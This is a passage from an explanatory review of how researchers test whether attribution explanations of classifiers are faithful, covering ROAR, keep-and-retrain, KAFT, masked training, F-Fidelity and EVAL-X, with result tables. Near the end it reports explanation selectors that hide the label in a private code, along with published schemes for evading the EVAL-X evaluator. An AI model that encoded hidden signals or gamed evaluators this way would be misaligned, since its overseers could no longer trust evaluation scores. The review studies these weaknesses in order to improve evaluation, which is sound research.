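| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories with questions) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients is the better method on both film-review datasets and worse than random in two other cells. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so no single method is a safe default. This conclusion is more convincing because Bastings and colleagues also reached it using a very different test, in which they planted shortcuts.

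The recursive version moves even further from the original model, because every ranking after the first comes from a retrained one. Madsen and colleagues state that it evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained model. It can be used to evaluate an attribution method on a task, but not the highlighting that a particular user sees.

### How removal can leak the label

Madsen and colleagues also found that accuracy sometimes rose as they masked more words, which should not happen if masking only removes information. They explain this with a thought experiment about the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews.

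Suppose "and" appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A classifier that uses only the presence or absence of "and" can get 60% right. An explanation of the correct label ranks "and" highly in positive reviews, where it supports the label, and low in negative ones. Removing the top-ranked words deletes "and" from the 60 positive reviews but leaves it in the 40 negative ones. A retrained classifier can now label every review containing "and" as negative and the rest as positive, and get 70% right. The removal has made the word more informative, so the explanation gets a worse score even though it described the word's original effect correctly.

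Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that this effect, which they call the Sign issue, distorted ROAR's results for images. A feature shared by two classes can count as evidence for one and against the other. ROAR removes the feature only where its score is high, and they prove that, under mild conditions, its remaining occurrences predict the label better than the feature did before.

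Even patches of the object itself can get negative scores. Suppose a patch raises a network's raw score for the correct class by 1 and its raw score for the only other class by 3. The probability of the correct class falls, because it depends on the difference between the two raw scores. A faithful attribution of that probability gives the patch a negative score, although the patch supports the correct class to some degree.

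Hooker and colleagues' table fits this account. With integrated gradients, a network trained on the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels reached 68.2% accuracy, and one trained on the highest-ranked tenth reached 70.4%. Both did better than a network trained on a random tenth, as expected if the informative pixels were at the two ends of the ranking. Squaring the scores, which removes their signs, was enough to move the three popular methods from below random to slightly above it.

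But Hooker and colleagues note that squaring alone doesn't explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The shape of the heatmaps may explain some of the rest. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo processed heatmaps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They trace the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks, which they also found in ROAD, the interpolation test. For example, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) proposes an attribution method that came slightly behind Grad-CAM on ROAR, and smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap. Like ROAD's interpolation, a retrained network probably recovers scattered pixels more easily than compact patches.

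### Keeping features, and training less

Cai and colleagues recommend keep-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues set aside because ROAR looked more discriminating. In the extended version of their paper (2025), Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR looked that way only because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned attributions.

They also propose two cheaper tests that start from the explained model instead of from scratch. Keep-and-fine-tune (KAFT) adjusts all its layers using 20% of the training images. KAFT-C uses 10% of the images and adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice of class. These are their results on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where the original network had 80.9% accuracy. Each test leaves 10% of the pixels:

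| Test | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR (lower is better) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| Keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |
| KAFT (higher is better) | 33.9% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| KAFT-C (higher is better) | 15.3% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 36.3% |

ROAR again ranks all three methods below random, while every version that keeps the top pixels ranks integrated gradients first. But on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, its lead over SmoothGrad under keep-and-retrain (83.9% to 83.5%) was smaller than the variation between training runs.

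Cai and colleagues report that KAFT-C is 100 times as fast as keep-and-retrain when it uses a tenth of the data for a tenth of the training passes. The same calculation gives speedups of 30, 80 and 300 times for their three small experiments, depending on how long the original training took. KAFT-C also needs attributions for far fewer images, which saves a lot of time when the attribution method is slow.

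KAFT-C stays closest to the model being explained because it changes only the final layer. But the frozen layers still process images unlike any they were trained on, so some of the original problem returns. On CIFAR-10, the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were enough for 83.9% accuracy after full retraining but only 31.6% with KAFT-C.

The evidence that these tests are better is also partly circular. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they treat agreement with that order as a sign that a test works. Integrated gradients has a further advantage because its reference input is the same as the replacement for the removed pixels.

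Their larger experiment is more persuasive because they did not expect its result. On Swin-T, a vision transformer, integrated gradients was barely distinguishable from random, while a version averaged over noisy inputs did well. One possible cause is cancellation. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the gradient is zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients therefore gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

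### Training the classifier on masked texts

A classifier doesn't need retraining after each explanation if it has already learned to handle texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues call their version of this approach counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. They choose these words at random because computing real explanations during training would take too long. Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

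Random masks have another advantage. Their position says nothing about the label, so the classifier can't learn the kind of clue that spoils ROAR.

This training also gives the model's confidence on a masked text a clear meaning. In Hase and colleagues' sentiment dictionary example, a model trained on lone mask tokens would learn to output the share of negative words in the dictionary, whatever its random seed. The fall in confidence when a word is masked would then reflect how much information that word had given the model.

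In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend the idea to any amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact. In the other half, they choose a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text and mask that share of its words. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

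Random masks are not the same as masks chosen by an explanation, so they also test whether explanation-guided masking produces familiar inputs. The test, MaSF, has three steps:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts and record the distribution of the numbers inside it.
2. Mask a test text according to an explanation, and calculate how extreme its internal numbers are compared with those distributions.
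3. Combine the results into one p-value for the whole set of masked texts. A low value means that the texts are out-of-distribution.

After this training, masked texts consistently passed the test. After ordinary training they often failed, and with every word masked, the ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class. A few datasets, including one of the artificial story tasks, still failed at 100% masking after the new training. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, because the models' accuracy at that masking level was as high as it could be. A pass means only that there was no evidence the input was unfamiliar, since no statistical test can prove that an input is familiar.

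With such a model, they mask the top-ranked words in steps, recompute the attributions after each step, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. They use the same area score as Recursive ROAR. On SST, Zhou and Shah's beam search scored 187%, leave-one-out 171% and integrated gradients 106%. Scores can exceed 100% because a model left with only the words that oppose the correct label can be pushed into the wrong answer, and so do worse than guessing.

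Whether an explanation should keep its signs depends on the test. Ignoring them cut leave-one-out to 55% and integrated gradients to 45% with a fixed model, but helped under ROAR, which retrains the model. When signs are kept, opposing features remain after the others are removed in both tests. A retrained model learns to use these features as clues to the correct label, but they lead a fixed model to the wrong one.

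Madsen and colleagues also argue that their training makes masking-based explanations more faithful. That is plausible, but they don't compare against ordinarily trained models, because they consider their metric invalid for those models. Beam search and leave-one-out score high partly because both methods resemble the test.

With both kinds of masked training, people use the same model that was scored, which is an important strength. However, that model may make predictions differently from the one they would otherwise have used. A classifier trained to work without "great" may learn to rely more on "superb", so its explanations don't necessarily apply to an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy.

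### A copy trained on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the deployed model on inputs with parts randomly removed, leaving the original unchanged. They use this copy to score every explanation method, so they need only one round of training, while ROAR needs many.

They also limit how much the test removes. If an explanation highlights $s$ of the $n$ features, and the copy's training removed at most a share $\beta$ of the input, the test removes a random fraction $\alpha$ of the highlighted features, where

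$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

and $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the user asked for. For example, take a review of 100 words with 40 highlighted, $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The test would remove 20 words without the limit, and removes 10 with it. It averages over different random choices of those 10.

To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took reasonable explanations and replaced increasing amounts of each with noise. A sound metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation with that order when the test removes highlighted features from images. Signs are arranged so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that removes a random part of the highlighted features but uses the original model.

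| Images and explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, plain removal and ROAR both ranked noisier explanations as better, which is strong evidence against using either uncritically on images. R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in the other three rows, so it seems that most of the improvement comes from removing fewer features at random and that fine-tuning matters only in the hardest case. When the test kept the highlighted features instead, all four metrics were perfect in every row.

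F-Fidelity had no ranking errors to correct in the text experiments with an LSTM. On SST, plain removal already ranked the noisy versions correctly, and F-Fidelity did marginally worse when the researchers checked each removal level separately (0.99 against 1.00). The comparison was easy because each version contained 20 percentage points more noise than the last, so it doesn't show that plain removal can correctly rank two competent methods for text.

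The limit on removal can also make an accurate explanation appear to have little effect. If a review repeats its verdict in many highlighted words, removing a quarter of them at random may leave enough to convey it.

### EVAL-X, a separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) addresses a different problem. When a classifier sees only the words that a selector has picked, those words are supposed to be the explanation. But if the two parts are trained together, the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its selection. For example, it might select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The classifier would then be accurate, even though the explanation contained no evidence from the review.

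EVAL-X is a separate model trained to predict true labels from randomly masked inputs. To evaluate an explanation, researchers give EVAL-X only the selected words and measure its accuracy. Because EVAL-X never learned the private code, it should not be able to predict the label from a full stop alone. The paper reports tests on artificial data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, along with radiologists' rankings of the X-ray explanations.

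Hsia and colleagues, who exploited the comprehensiveness metric by detecting masked texts, found two ways to evade EVAL-X on film reviews. They counted an explanation as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy on the selected words was more than 10 percentage points below the original classifier's 92.5%.

Their simpler scheme first gets the predicted label. It then selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data, using the ratio

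$$\frac{\text{frequency of the word in texts with the predicted label}}{\text{frequency of the word in other texts}}$$

It uses nothing else from the classifier. EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5% with one word and 77.6% with five, low enough to flag those versions. The ten-word version passed at 83.7%, and with 100 words the accuracy was 92.4%, almost the same as the classifier's.

The other scheme queries EVAL-X directly to find a single word that makes it output the predicted label, then selects that word, so EVAL-X's accuracy matches the classifier's exactly. For the case without access to EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it on the same data and selected words by majority vote. This version passed with selections of 50 words or more.

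EVAL-X's score for the first scheme is defensible, because words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, unlike a full stop. But the same words would get the same score if the classifier had relied on the director's name. The score measures whether the highlighted words justify the label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Hase and colleagues similarly object that scores from a separate evaluator may not reflect the model that does the task.

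### Evaluating a large deployed model

Most of these experiments used models small enough to train many times. The remedies differ greatly in what they would require for a large model that is already in use:

| Remedy | Model that gets the score | What the user must train | Large deployed model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR, keep-and-retrain | New models trained from scratch | One for each method, removal level and repetition | Impractical |
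| Recursive ROAR | Retrained models, which also supply the later explanations | The same number, one after another | Impractical |
| KAFT | The explained model, with all layers adjusted | One adjusted copy for each method and removal level | Possible but expensive, with access to the weights |
| KAFT-C | The explained model with a new final layer | Final layers only | Possible for a classifier, with access to the weights |
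| Counterfactual training, masked fine-tuning | The deployed model itself | The model, once, before use | Only if its developer trained it this way |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | One copy for all methods | Possible, with access to the weights |
| EVAL-X | A separate evaluator | One evaluator | Yes, even without the weights, but the score is not about the deployed model |

Masked training is the most attractive option for a developer who can plan ahead, because one round of training lets anyone evaluate explanations of the real model afterwards. The evidence so far comes from BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in blanks before they were trained as classifiers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave for future work models that generate text one token at a time. They suggest adding mask tokens to such a model's training, or telling an instruction-following model that parts of the text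 are redacted.

There is some reason to doubt that either would be enough. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model, much larger than RoBERTa, on questions with missing words, and it still showed missingness bias.
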